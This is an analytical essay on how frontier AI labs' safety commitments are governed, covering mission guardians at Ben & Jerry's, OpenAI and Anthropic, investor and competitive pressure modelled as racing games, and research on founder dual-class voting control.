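The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The board says that in 2008 it saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, by objecting when the chief executive wanted to close it.

The public conflict began over Israel. Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territories that Israel captured in 1967. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The board publicly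 disowned a promise, added by the chief executive, that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

More than 30 American states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and at least half a dozen of them ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. New York's main fund had held $111 million of its shares. Zinger, whose licence the Ben & Jerry's directors had set out to end, sued. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor, bought shares, urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and joined Unilever's board in July 2022. The month before, Unilever had overridden the Ben & Jerry's directors and settled with Zinger. It gave him ownership of the ice cream business in Israel and the territories, including the rights to the Hebrew name, and he could sell there for as long as he liked.

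The board sued Unilever and settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the agreement.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed in December 2025. Magnum then imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two of her colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes.

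### Too little and too much

Critics usually worry that mission guardians will do too little. A company can reward a manager for higher profits, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much good a trustee has done for humanity. Guardians therefore have little to gain from a fight, and they face founders, investors and employees who would prefer them to give way.

Fried and Reiter accept this and add the opposite danger, that people who answer to nobody can pursue a mission too hard or too clumsily. The arrangement has arguably worked as intended if they harm investors but advance the mission, but it has plainly failed if they harm both, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble." They place Ben & Jerry's in this category, along with OpenAI's board in 2023. After that board tried to dismiss Altman, he returned and most of the directors left.

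Fried and Reiter call guardians fully insulated if investors cannot remove them, as at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees are only partly insulated, because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the arrangement. They call this power a kill switch and expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, since trustees will avoid provoking investors who can remove them. They acknowledge that trustees who are easier to stop are also less able to protect the public, so the kill switch reduces the risk that guardians will do too much but increases the risk that they will do too little.

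They also doubt that investors would use the switch when humanity was at risk, partly because the public or the government might punish them for it. That assumes investors and trustees would agree about the risk. The harder case is a model with ambiguous test results, where the trustees see a danger and the investors see a costly delay. The investors could then remove the trustees because they sincerely believed the trustees were being unreasonable.

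Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's current directors to repeat the events of 2023. They think the directors are more likely, for now, to let profit come first, but worry about the long run. Nobody who signed the Ben & Jerry's agreement in 2000 imagined that later directors would fight Unilever over Israel. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the designer of such an arrangement has to imagine successors "who are not as congenial" as the people now in office. The designers wanted guardians because leaders leave, change and make mistakes, but the same is true of guardians, and a body that elects its own members may have nobody to correct it.

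### Two failures out of two

The theory rests on three firms, and only two of them had fully insulated guardians. Both of those firms suffered a crisis, but even if such arrangements failed only a third of the time, both would fail one time in nine. The two firms are also very different. Ben & Jerry's guardians shared power with a parent company and went 21 years without an open break, while OpenAI's had complete legal control under a structure that dated from its start as a nonprofit. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a comparable test.

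It is also unclear how much the Ben & Jerry's board cost Unilever. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the announcement, and Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the fall is attributed to rising commodity prices in the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for it. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after both the boycott and a failed attempt to buy a business from the drug company GSK. The directors caused Unilever real trouble, but nobody has separated their share of these losses from the rest.

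It is fairer to compare the result with what would have happened without the board than with what the board wanted. The claim that it achieved the opposite of its mission rests on the second comparison. Zinger would probably have gone on selling ice cream under licence anyway, so the board's failure left its cause only somewhat worse off. The 2022 settlement promised money to groups and farmers that the board wanted to help, but it is unclear how much of it arrived. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose in 2023 and 2024, and that an arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable. The board claims that Unilever also failed to pay the farmers as promised, which Unilever denies. If the board did save the Waterbury factory, that should be counted too. The OpenAI case is also hard to judge, because nobody knows how safe the company would have been if its directors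 had not removed Altman.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the Ben & Jerry's board exceeded its mandate. The company's articles described its social mission as "nonpartisan," and the listed priorities were matters such as sustainable farming and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. If Fried and Reiter are right, the mission's vagueness contributed to the disaster alongside the directors' insulation, and a duty to benefit humanity is even vaguer. Magnum's new rules also cast doubt on how insulated the board was, because the directors whom no investor could remove were all gone within weeks of the listing. Unless a court reverses those changes, the board's insulation was weaker than it looked on paper.

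Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers. He doesn't identify the dispute or the side that hired him. His involvement is a reason to read the account of the costs with care, but most of its facts come from court filings and news reports that anyone can check. Morley and colleagues have an interest on the other side of the argument because they helped design the trust they describe.

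Fried and Reiter mainly compare guardians who answer to investors with guardians who answer to nobody. They leave out one possible remedy, which is to make guardians answer to other people with a stake in the mission. Hwang and Lund describe the foundation that owns DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies the safety of ships. A council of 45 members chooses the foundation's board. Employees have seven seats, and the council elects 19 members itself. Seven outside organisations, including associations of shipowners and marine insurers, fill the other 19 seats. Shipowners and insurers lose money when ships sink, so they have a reason to notice if the guardians stop doing their job. A frontier lab could give some of its trustee seats to cybersecurity agencies or insurers, although it would then have to stop its customers from using their seats to press for faster releases.

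### A safety office written into law

The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme is a closer parallel to AI safety than a brewer or a drug company, because the Navy wants its ships at sea and the programme's director sets their safety standards. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it from the late 1940s until January 1982, when the Reagan administration retired him at 82. He had built the programme around himself, holding positions in both the Navy and the civilian agency responsible for nuclear energy, and personally interviewing the officers who wanted to join.

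Right after Rickover left, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which turned this personal arrangement into a permanent office, and in 1984 Congress gave the order's terms the force of law. One director is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, including training their operators. The director reports to both the secretary of the Navy and the secretary of energy and serves for eight years, much longer than most senior military appointments. The two secretaries can end the term early only if they agree. In Fried and Reiter's terms, the director is partly insulated, because a secretary who is impatient with a safety rule needs the other's consent to dismiss the person enforcing it.

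The Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident, under Rickover or in the more than forty years since. The statute does not fully explain this record, because Rickover's first successors had served under him and the programme has continued to promote people who spent their careers in it. His standards may have survived through training and selection as much as through the statute. But the statute protected the office in which those people worked once Rickover no longer had the power to do so.

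A frontier lab would find parts of this hard to copy. The Navy's reactor program has no shareholders, and it doesn't lose customers to a rival if a submarine stays in port. Engineers also broadly agree on what a reactor accident is, whereas AI developers still disagree about which test results should stop a release. The terms of the director's job are easier to copy. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, however, trustees served one-year terms, and stockholders could change the trustees' powers without an act of Congress.

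## The case that money, staff and rivals override both

Congress pays for the Navy's reactors however strict their safety rules are, but a frontier lab has to keep persuading investors to pay for its computers. It also hires from a small group of researchers whom its rivals want. According to the third answer, anyone who can withhold money, computing power or skilled work has leverage over the lab that is not set out in its charter, and will use it when caution becomes expensive. On this view, leaders then give way or lose their jobs, and trustees stop using their legal powers even though they still have them.

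The result is mission drift, the gradual replacement of a company's social purpose by the pursuit of profit. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) described how this could happen at a listed company, calling it "amoral drift." In its example, a bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company, planning to make it more profitable by making it "dirty." Most shareholders might prefer it to stay clean. But each has so few votes that their own decision to sell hardly affects the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and take the money. Directors who want to keep control expect this and make the company dirty themselves. Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could prevent this by taking power away from shareholders, for instance with dual-class shares or a board like a charitable foundation's.

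### Staff and suppliers who own shares

OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies gave shares to their employees and to the technology companies that supplied their computing power. These groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders," want profits as much as any shareholder does and can also bring the company to a halt.

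Young companies pay employees in shares because they have little cash and banks seldom lend to businesses with such uncertain prospects. Shares give employees more reason to take risks. People on a fixed salary have a reason to prefer caution, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Employees with shares gain a lot if it succeeds, and AI researchers have little to fear if it fails because another lab will hire them. A sale of OpenAI employees' shares that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

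Employees can threaten to leave together, as almost all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Microsoft could offer them jobs, and it also owned the servers OpenAI used. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut it off. Venture capitalists can refuse to invest more. They expect a few great successes to pay for many failures, so they have a reason to favour risky strategies.

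The chapter considers two remedies for drift. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years. But a board that has already drifted may measure safety generously, and some dangers will take longer than that to appear. A lab could also borrow through special bonds and pay staff in cash instead of shares. One proposed bond needs no repayment if the company achieves its social goals, and another turns into shares, at the existing owners' expense, if the founders abandon the mission, but few investors would want either. Employees who think the dangers are exaggerated can also move to a lab that pays more and attaches fewer conditions. The chapter suggests that drift may be inevitable because each remedy depends on people who are already willing to give up some profit.

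The evidence for this theory is weaker than its logic. The chapter describes its account of OpenAI's crisis as speculation, and a single episode cannot show whether the staff acted for money or out of loyalty to Altman. The chapter also deals with private companies, but SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed their shares. Their employees can now sell more easily, and those who sell no longer have a financial reason to oppose caution. Listing also brings in the scattered shareholders described in the original theory, although a hostile bidder could not take over SpaceX without Musk's votes.

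### The power to close the company

Venture capitalists usually invest in stages, so a company that is running out of cash has to satisfy them again before each new round. Weiss (2026) shows in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that this can prevent even a perfectly public-spirited controller from getting the best result for society. Suppose a product would do society 5 units of good, and a safety feature would raise that to 15. The only available investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product at once, without the feature. The controller gives in because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses 10. If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the controller lets the company close, and society loses the 5 units of good.

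Only a controller who refused every compromise would be immune to such threats, and Weiss thinks that person would serve society badly by blocking useful products. Sincere people may therefore be in charge of a lab that gives in to its investors. Weiss recommends asking which person's or company's departure would hurt the lab most, since the answer may be a better guide to who controls it than the board seats are.

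Investors often back a young company because of its founders, so a famous founder's threat to leave may endanger the company as much as an investor's withdrawal. Sought-after founders can also bargain over formal rights. The law firm Goodwin, in *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), describes AI companies whose founders have obtained limits on investors' usual vetoes. The balance can shift toward investors as a company grows. Weiss notes that OpenAI could insist on an unusual structure when it had a rare concentration of talent, but that investors reportedly pressed harder for changes as its need for capital grew.

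Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in late 2023 that the need for capital weakens a structure before anyone has to test it. According to Matteo Gatti's review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, Tallarita expects investors to prefer companies that leave open the possibility of large profits. A company that ruled them out completely would struggle to raise money. Even if it succeeded, a rival could hire its staff and use their knowledge without the restrictions, in effect buying the company without paying its shareholders. Tallarita allowed that a watertight design might exist, but wrote that "no corporate planner has come up with one," according to Board Agenda (2023). He thought the best hope for a private solution was to make safety profitable, and that governments would have to deal with catastrophic risks.

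Directors appointed to protect the public have no money or computing power to withhold. *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (Levine-Schnur and Ofir, 2025) argues that companies which mix profit with a public purpose combine the weaknesses of businesses and nonprofits without the strengths of either. In a passage quoted by Fried and Reiter, it calls the influence of such directors "largely symbolic," because they usually lack shareholders' support or financial leverage. That goes too far for directors who can dismiss a chief executive or halt a release, but without that support or leverage they may hesitate to do so, because the company will still need funding and staff afterwards.

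### Two labs and one danger

Suppose that two labs must each decide whether to wait for better safeguards or press ahead with a more powerful model. In this invented example, all amounts are in billions of dollars. The market is worth 20. The labs share it equally if they make the same choice, but a lab that presses ahead alone takes 16 and leaves 4. If one lab presses ahead, there is a 7.5% chance of a disaster. If both do, the chance is 10%, because the second model adds less danger to a world that already has the first. A disaster costs each lab 40, whichever of them caused it. Each lab's expected profit, with Lab A's first, is then:

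| | Lab B waits | Lab B presses ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A waits | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| Lab A presses ahead | 13, 1 | 6, 6 |

Each lab earns more by pressing ahead, whatever its rival does, so both press ahead and earn 6. If both had waited, they would have earned 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' real position. A lab that waits alone gives up 5 and reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 7.5%, a quarter of the reduction if both waited. Fried and Reiter likewise expect mission guardians at one or two labs to do society little good, because other labs will rush to take the profits those labs give up.

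A small reduction in risk may still be worth a lot. If a disaster would do the public 1,000 units of harm, lowering its probability by 2.5 percentage points is worth 25, five times what the careful lab gives up. But the lab makes the sacrifice and the public gets most of the benefit. A lab that keeps doing this may also fall so far behind that its caution no longer affects the risk.

The result depends on how much of the damage the labs would suffer themselves. If each lab's own loss from a disaster were between 80 and 240, it would do best to wait if its rival waited and press ahead if its rival did, so each would be willing to wait if it could trust the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites scholars who see competition between countries as a trust dilemma of this kind. If the loss were above 240, each lab would wait whatever its rival did.

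In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in a more realistic model, in which two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and mutual restraint are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, and harder when the firms are impatient.

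The companies that own frontier labs are generally worth more than $240 billion. A leader who believed the example's probabilities and expected a disaster to destroy the company would therefore wait. Leaders who press ahead must think the danger is smaller or the reward much larger than in the example, so their beliefs matter as well as their circumstances.

Customers could also change the result if some of them moved to a lab that waits while its rival presses ahead. If those customers are worth more than 3 to each lab, both labs can safely wait. If they are worth more than 5, each lab does better by waiting whatever its rival does. A fine of the same size for pressing ahead would have the same effect. But customers and regulators can respond only if they know which lab took the risk.

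An agreement without fines could also work if the labs expected to face the same choice repeatedly. A lab that secretly broke it would gain 3 in each round until its rival noticed, and lose 4 in every later round once both pressed ahead. If a lab values each round at *δ* times the one before, and its rival takes *k* rounds to notice, cheating does not pay as long as

*δ*ᵏ ≥ 3/7.

*δ* has to be at least 0.43 if the rival notices after one round and at least 0.81 if it takes four, so slower detection requires both labs to care much more about the future. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

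The losses from taking risks may also come much later than the profits. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a company earns more in every round by developing unsafely, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that it will lose everything when the race ends. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Investors or employees who could sell their shares in the third round would have little reason to worry about a loss at the end.

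### More than two labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and each hopes to win a prize by arriving early. It will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes at least this much accumulated risk:

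*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers the threshold is 8.3% a month. Under a rule that bound all the labs equally and maximised only their joint profits, a delay that removed 0.25% would be acceptable.

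In Gan's model, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 6%. A single lab that adopts the slower pace achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway. The chance of catastrophe while racing also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition to match, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

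Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, forcing every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing harder.

Competition can also reduce what a lab knows about the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a faster race leaves less time to study each generation of models and draws people away from safety research. So even a leader who intends to stop at the first clear warning may never receive one.

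### Paying for restraint

Defenders of the first answer, that safety depends on leaders, can accept all this and reply that competition determines how much a company loses by showing restraint, but its leader still decides whether to accept that loss. Anthropic's confrontation with the Department of Defense, which Goldblatt credits to its leader's conviction, is the obvious example. A founder whom investors cannot replace may even use the third answer's mechanism to promote restraint, by threatening to leave unless the company delays a release. This is a good objection to the claim that drift is inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that it is likely, since a leader may have to accept further losses with every new model.

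Employees with shares can also demand safety. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask their own employers to stop alone, and profit-seeking employees in the two-lab example should also prefer a common slowdown.

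Structure can also reduce the financial pressure on a lab. The investor in Weiss's example has power only because the company has no other source of money. A lab with a cash reserve and several suppliers of computing power could refuse such an investor's demands. Voting rules that prevent a hostile takeover remove the threat that Hart and Zingales described, but none of these measures stops a competitor from taking the lab's customers.

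### What each answer predicts

The three answers make different predictions for each of the three strains on a promise:

| Strain | If leaders decide | If structure decides | If money, staff and rivals decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change of leadership | Safety decisions change to match the new leader's convictions, even under the same structure | Decisions stay much the same where guardians are strong, and change more where they are weak | Decisions stay much the same unless funding, staff or competition changes too |
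| Pressure from investors and competitors | Committed leaders keep costly promises, and others weaken them | Labs with strong guardians keep costly promises, and guardians sometimes overrule managers | Labs weaken promises at about the same time, starting with those that most need money or have fallen behind |
| Government coercion | Resistance depends on who is in charge | Labs with strong guardians resist longer, within the law | Labs give way when refusal would cost them essential business, and resist when staff or customers reward it |

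A change of leadership is a good test of whether safety depends on individual leaders. It is a poor way to decide whether institutional structure matters more than pressure from money, staff and rivals, because both explanations predict continuity at a lab with strong guardians. Comparing labs that have different structures but face similar commercial pressure would be a better way to tell those two explanations apart.

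The third answer is the easiest to defend after the fact, because a broken promise can be attributed to strong commercial pressure and a kept one to weak pressure. A fair test therefore has to estimate the pressure in advance, for instance from the revenue at stake and whether rivals already sell a similar model. If a lab gave up a lot of revenue to keep a promise while its rivals took the business, and did the same with its next model, that would be strong evidence against the third answer.

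## Whether founder voting control protects a mission or entrenches a person

A founder with enough votes can give up much of the company's revenue to keep a promise, or break the promise for personal reasons, because investors cannot dismiss them. Dual-class shares make both possible by letting founders control decisions without bearing a matching share of the losses from bad ones. Economists have long argued about whether founders use this control mostly to keep promises or for personal reasons.

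### Votes without ownership

Suppose a company has 1,100 shares. The founder owns 100 with ten votes each, and the public owns 1,000 with one vote each. Each side has 1,000 votes, so one more share would give the founder a majority. A founder can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote while owning about 9.1% of the company.

More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company in shares with *k* votes each, while everybody else has one vote a share, casts this fraction of the votes:

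*ks* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)

A founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company, in shares with *k* votes each, has a majority of the votes once *s* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1), if all other shares have one vote. With ten votes a share, an owner of 13% has 60% of the votes, which matches Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta. High-vote shares usually become one-vote shares when their owner sells them, so a founder who goes from 30% of the company to 10% by selling shares still has 53% of the votes, down from 81%.

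| Founder's share of the company | Share of the votes, at ten votes a share | Founder's part of a $10 billion loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 34% | $0.5 billion |
| 10% | 53% | $1 billion |
| 20% | 71% | $2 billion |
| 40% | 87% | $4 billion |

A founder with 5% of the shares would need more than 19 votes a share, or allies among the other shareholders, to have a majority. Some companies grant more than ten votes a share, as Anthropic did with its founder share.

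### The price of a decision

If a founder controls a company but owns 5% of it, a decision that costs the company $10 billion costs the founder $500 million and the other shareholders $9.5 billion. The founder may still want to go ahead because of private benefits of control, which are benefits that go to whoever controls the company and not to other shareholders. They include generous pay, deals with the founder's other businesses, fame and power. A purely selfish founder will go ahead if these benefits are worth more than the founder's share of the loss, which is $500 million here but would be $10 billion for a sole owner.

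The same calculation applies to a costly safety measure. If delaying a dangerous model would cost the company $10 billion, a founder with voting control and a 5% stake can protect the public at a personal cost of $500 million. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so he would lose about $200 million.

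A hired chief executive with 5% of the shares would lose no more money than the founder in either case, but could also be fired. Voting control removes that risk for selfish and public-spirited leaders equally, though selfish and public-spirited decisions may not be equally common. A founder may badly want to be first to build the most powerful AI system, which favours speed. But a founder with 5% receives only $500 million of a $10 billion profit from an unsafe release, so money is a weaker temptation than it would be for a sole owner. The founder's other motives have more influence on the outcome when the stake is smaller.

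Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a founder wants voting control to protect a mission or to keep power. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of research, quotes Elon Musk telling Tesla's investors in 2025 that he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted." He may have meant that investors would ruin a valuable project or misuse the robots, or simply that he wanted to keep the power himself.

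The law limits some private benefits, for instance by letting shareholders challenge a company's deals with its controller. But Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, legal scholars who appeared on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, say that Delaware's Senate Bill 21, a 2025 law, substantially weakens the constraints on controllers. They count more than 900 controlled public companies in the United States, most incorporated in Delaware.

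### Vision, and how long it lasts

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, think most founders want control to protect a vision rather than to exploit other shareholders. A vision here is any business strategy that the founder believes will earn above-market returns. Because a strategy takes years to carry out, investors who see disappointing early results cannot easily tell whether the cause is an incompetent or lazy founder, a temporary setback, or bad luck. Even with the same information as the founder, they may disagree about the future. Investors with the power to close the business or dismiss the founder may therefore do so too early. A founder who keeps control can carry on despite their doubts, and if the strategy works, all shareholders benefit in proportion to their shares.

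Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and shut it down after he insisted on perfecting the design before starting production. At his second, investors replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the great corporate successes. But Leland also did well, selling Ford's design under the name Cadillac. Goshen and Hamdani accept that the story shows how much founders value control, not that founders are always right.

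Ford's delays resemble a decision to keep testing an AI model while investors want to sell it. The theory justifies that decision only if the founder expects the delay to be profitable eventually. Goshen and Hamdani distinguish vision, whose rewards go to every shareholder, from satisfactions that only the founder enjoys, such as pride or political power. A founder who permanently gives up profit to protect strangers fits neither description. Their main analysis also assumes that the controller owns most of the equity as well as most of the votes, and so would bear most of the loss from a mistake, unlike a founder with 5% of the equity.

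Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, argue that the costs of control rise as the controller's stake shrinks. Stakes usually shrink because founders sell shares over the years and companies issue new ones. In an earlier article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, they argued that the benefits of control also tend to fade. The person best suited to lead a young company may no longer be the best choice decades later, when its technology and markets have changed. But the founder has little reason to give up control that no longer benefits the company. A founder with a 5% stake might prefer keeping control to the $500 million they would gain if giving it up made the company worth $10 billion more.

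Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019, revised 2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, combine the two arguments in one model. A founder decides at the start how much effort to put into the company. In year *t* the founder then diverts a fraction *b* of its cash to private benefits:

*b*ₜ = *φ* × (1 − exp(−*τt*))

Here *φ* is the largest fraction of the cash the founder could divert and *τ* is the speed at which the founder becomes entrenched. If *φ* were 20% and *τ* were 0.1, for example, the founder would divert 8% of the cash after five years and 17% after twenty. Shareholders with ordinary voting rights would dismiss the founder as soon as the hard work was done, and a founder who expects this works less hard. Permanent control solves that problem but lets the diversion grow, so in the model a dual-class company is at first worth more than a similar company with ordinary shares,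 and later less.

### What the finance studies found

*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) presents the first comprehensive dataset of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Market value relative to the value of assets (Tobin's *q*) was higher in companies where insiders held a larger share of the equity and lower where they held a larger share of the votes.

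To test whether the votes caused the lower value, they looked for instruments, characteristics that influence a company's choice of share structure but have no other connection with its value. The best predictor of dual-class shares was a person's name in the company's name. But such a name also suggests that the founder or the founder's family is still involved, which may affect value directly. In these tests, the link between votes and value lost almost all its statistical significance, while the link between insiders' financial stake and value mostly held.

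Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked for ways controllers might waste money. Their largest sample had 2,440 observations of 503 companies from the same list between 1995 and 2003. For each company, they divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity. Where this ratio was higher, chief executives earned more, outside shareholders valued each dollar of the company's cash less, and large investments added less to shareholders' wealth. Share prices also reacted worse to acquisitions, and managers were less likely to call off a deal that the market disliked. These patterns are consistent with private benefits growing with the gap between votes and ownership. But the researchers thought no credible instrumental variables existed, so their results are mostly correlations.

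Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) examined how the valuation of dual-class companies changed in the years after listing. Using American listings from 1980 to 2019, they matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies that had listed within two years of them and were similar in industry, assets and earlier profitability. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies averaged a *q* of 3.20, against 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. After controlling for other differences, the premium lasted until the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh. Only companies run by founders under 49 had the initial premium. The discount in the seventh and eighth years came mainly from companies where the gap between insiders' votes and equity had widened, as one would expect from Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument.

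Kim and colleagues studied companies that changed their share structure. About 1,150 American companies had dual-class shares at some time between 1971 and 2022. About 230 of these had switched from ordinary shares, and about 350 had abandoned dual-class shares. Before the change, these companies had followed much the same path as companies that did not switch. In the year of a switch to dual-class shares, *q* rose by 0.21 relative to companies that did not switch, but this advantage had essentially vanished ten years later. The number of patents, a proxy for the founder's effort, stayed higher. When a company no more than twelve years old announced the switch, its share price rose by 2.9% on average. The reaction was 3.5 percentage points worse for older companies.

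The most recent figures come from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 90 operating companies that went public in the United States in 2025. Of these, 37 had dual-class shares, or 41%, compared with about 10% of all listings since 1980. Among technology companies the figure was 15 out of 31. Ritter also calculated what a buyer would have earned over three years by holding the shares of each company that listed between 1980 and 2024. These are the average returns after subtracting those of established companies of similar size and valuation:

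| Type of company | Dual-class | Single-class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | 18.6% | −2.4% |
| Other | −12.1% | −13.8% |
| All | −1.9% | −9.7% |

The difference is large in technology and small elsewhere. Three years is also too short to show the discount that Cremers and colleagues found from the seventh year on.

### Why the studies disagree

Companies choose their own share structures, and whatever led to that choice may also affect their value. When investors are eager to buy into a company, its founder can demand both a high price and extra votes, and the price will be high whether or not the votes do any good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) traces the rise of founder-dominated public companies largely to the growth of venture capital, which lets founders delay listing until they no longer need to dilute their control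 to raise money. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this in nearly 6,000 American listings. Founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, and founders were more likely to keep control in industries where private money was plentiful.

Dual-class companies have also changed since the 1990s, when family firms and media groups dominated. Many recent ones are technology companies that their founders still run. This may be why Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) found that dual-class companies listed from 1990 to 1998 sold at a discount from the start, whereas Cremers and colleagues found a premium. Family control is particularly hard to separate from share structure, because a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of the dual-class companies that Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied. Comparing dual-class companies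 with ordinary ones may therefore measure the effect of families instead.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure control. Suppose two founders each hold 60% of the votes in their companies, but one owns 40% of the equity and the other 10%. The gap between votes and equity is 20 percentage points at the first company and 50 at the second. If the second does worse, a study that uses only the gap will seem to show that voting power does harm, even though both founders have the same share of votes. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a low financial stake often explains such results better than a high share of votes does. This is a concern for frontier labs because some of their founders own very little equity.

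A company can also have a low valuation and still give investors a good return. Buyers who expect a founder to take private benefits will pay less at the start, and they will earn a normal return if the founder takes no more than they expected. Smart and colleagues found this pattern. Ritter's returns therefore show whether investors did better than they expected, but provide little evidence on whether founder control made the companies better.

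When a government imposes a structure, it removes much of the problem that companies choose their own. In 1930 dual-class companies made up half the value of the Belgian stock market, and the exchange began to mark them in its lists, with one asterisk for companies that had used the structure since their incorporation and two for those that had adopted it later. In 1934 parliament abolished the structure. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that the shares of late adopters fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose on the abolition. The shares of early adopters did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly on the abolition. This fits the view that founder control can be useful when it is part of the original bargain and harmful when insiders add it later. But the news reached all the companies at once, which tends to make their share prices move together, and Adams and Ferreira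 point out that the study does not account for this.

### Are controlling founders harder to remove?

If dual-class shares entrench leaders, chief executives should last longer at companies that have them. Adams and Ferreira found no statistically significant difference among 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. Over the ten years after listing, the chief executive could expect to spend 6.5 years in the job at a single-class company and 6.2 at a dual-class one. For founders, the gap was seven weeks. Founders lasted about a year longer than other chief executives under both structures.

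Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) matched each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies to two similar single-class companies. The typical chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at the dual-class companies and 4.4 at the others. Takeovers accounted for the whole difference, because buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. In companies that remained independent, about 7% of chief executives left each year under either structure, and poor performance seemed to cause a similar share of departures.

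Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015) argue that extra votes might make a founder easier to replace. In an ordinary company, a more capable rival has to buy a large block of the founder's shares to take control, and the founder, who knows more about their value, may hold out for too high a price. If votes can be sold separately from shares, the founder can sell control, keep most of the shares and profit from the rival's better management. This works if the founder mainly wants the company to be valuable, but a founder who wants to decide the future of AI has no reason to sell the votes.

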